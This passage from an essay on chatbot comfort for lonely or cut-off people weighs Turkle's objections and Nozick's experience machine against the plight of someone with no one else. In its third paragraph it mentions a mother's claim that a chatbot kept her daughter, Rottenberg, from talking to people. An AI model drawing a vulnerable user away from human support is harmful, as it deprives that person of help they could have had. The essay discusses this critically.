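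He might also have nobody else. People who enter Nozick's machine give up real friends for imaginary ones, but a person whose family has cut him off and who is afraid of the crisis line has no such friends to give up. He may agree with everything Turkle says about what the chatbot's comfort lacks and still reasonably prefer it to no comfort at all, much as a lonely person may be glad of a voice on the radio. He has even more reason to prefer it if the chatbot also helps him find someone to call in the morning.

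Turkle responds to the claim that "there are no people for these jobs" by saying that the money that goes into AI therapy could train therapists and rebuild places where people meet, so the shortage is partly a choice. She may well be right, but the young man can't change how that money is spent tonight. Her argument is about what governments and companies should pay for, and it would be cruel to use it as a reason to end his chat.

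The reply is weaker for people who do have someone. If Rottenberg's mother is right that the chatbot kept her daughter from talking to people, Rottenberg missed human support she could have had, and she was in no state to judge whether the chatbot's comfort was worth that loss. A chatbot usually can't tell whether a user is alone or only feels alone. It can ask who else knows, and if the user says nobody, it can ask what he thinks would happen if he told someone, such as his sister.
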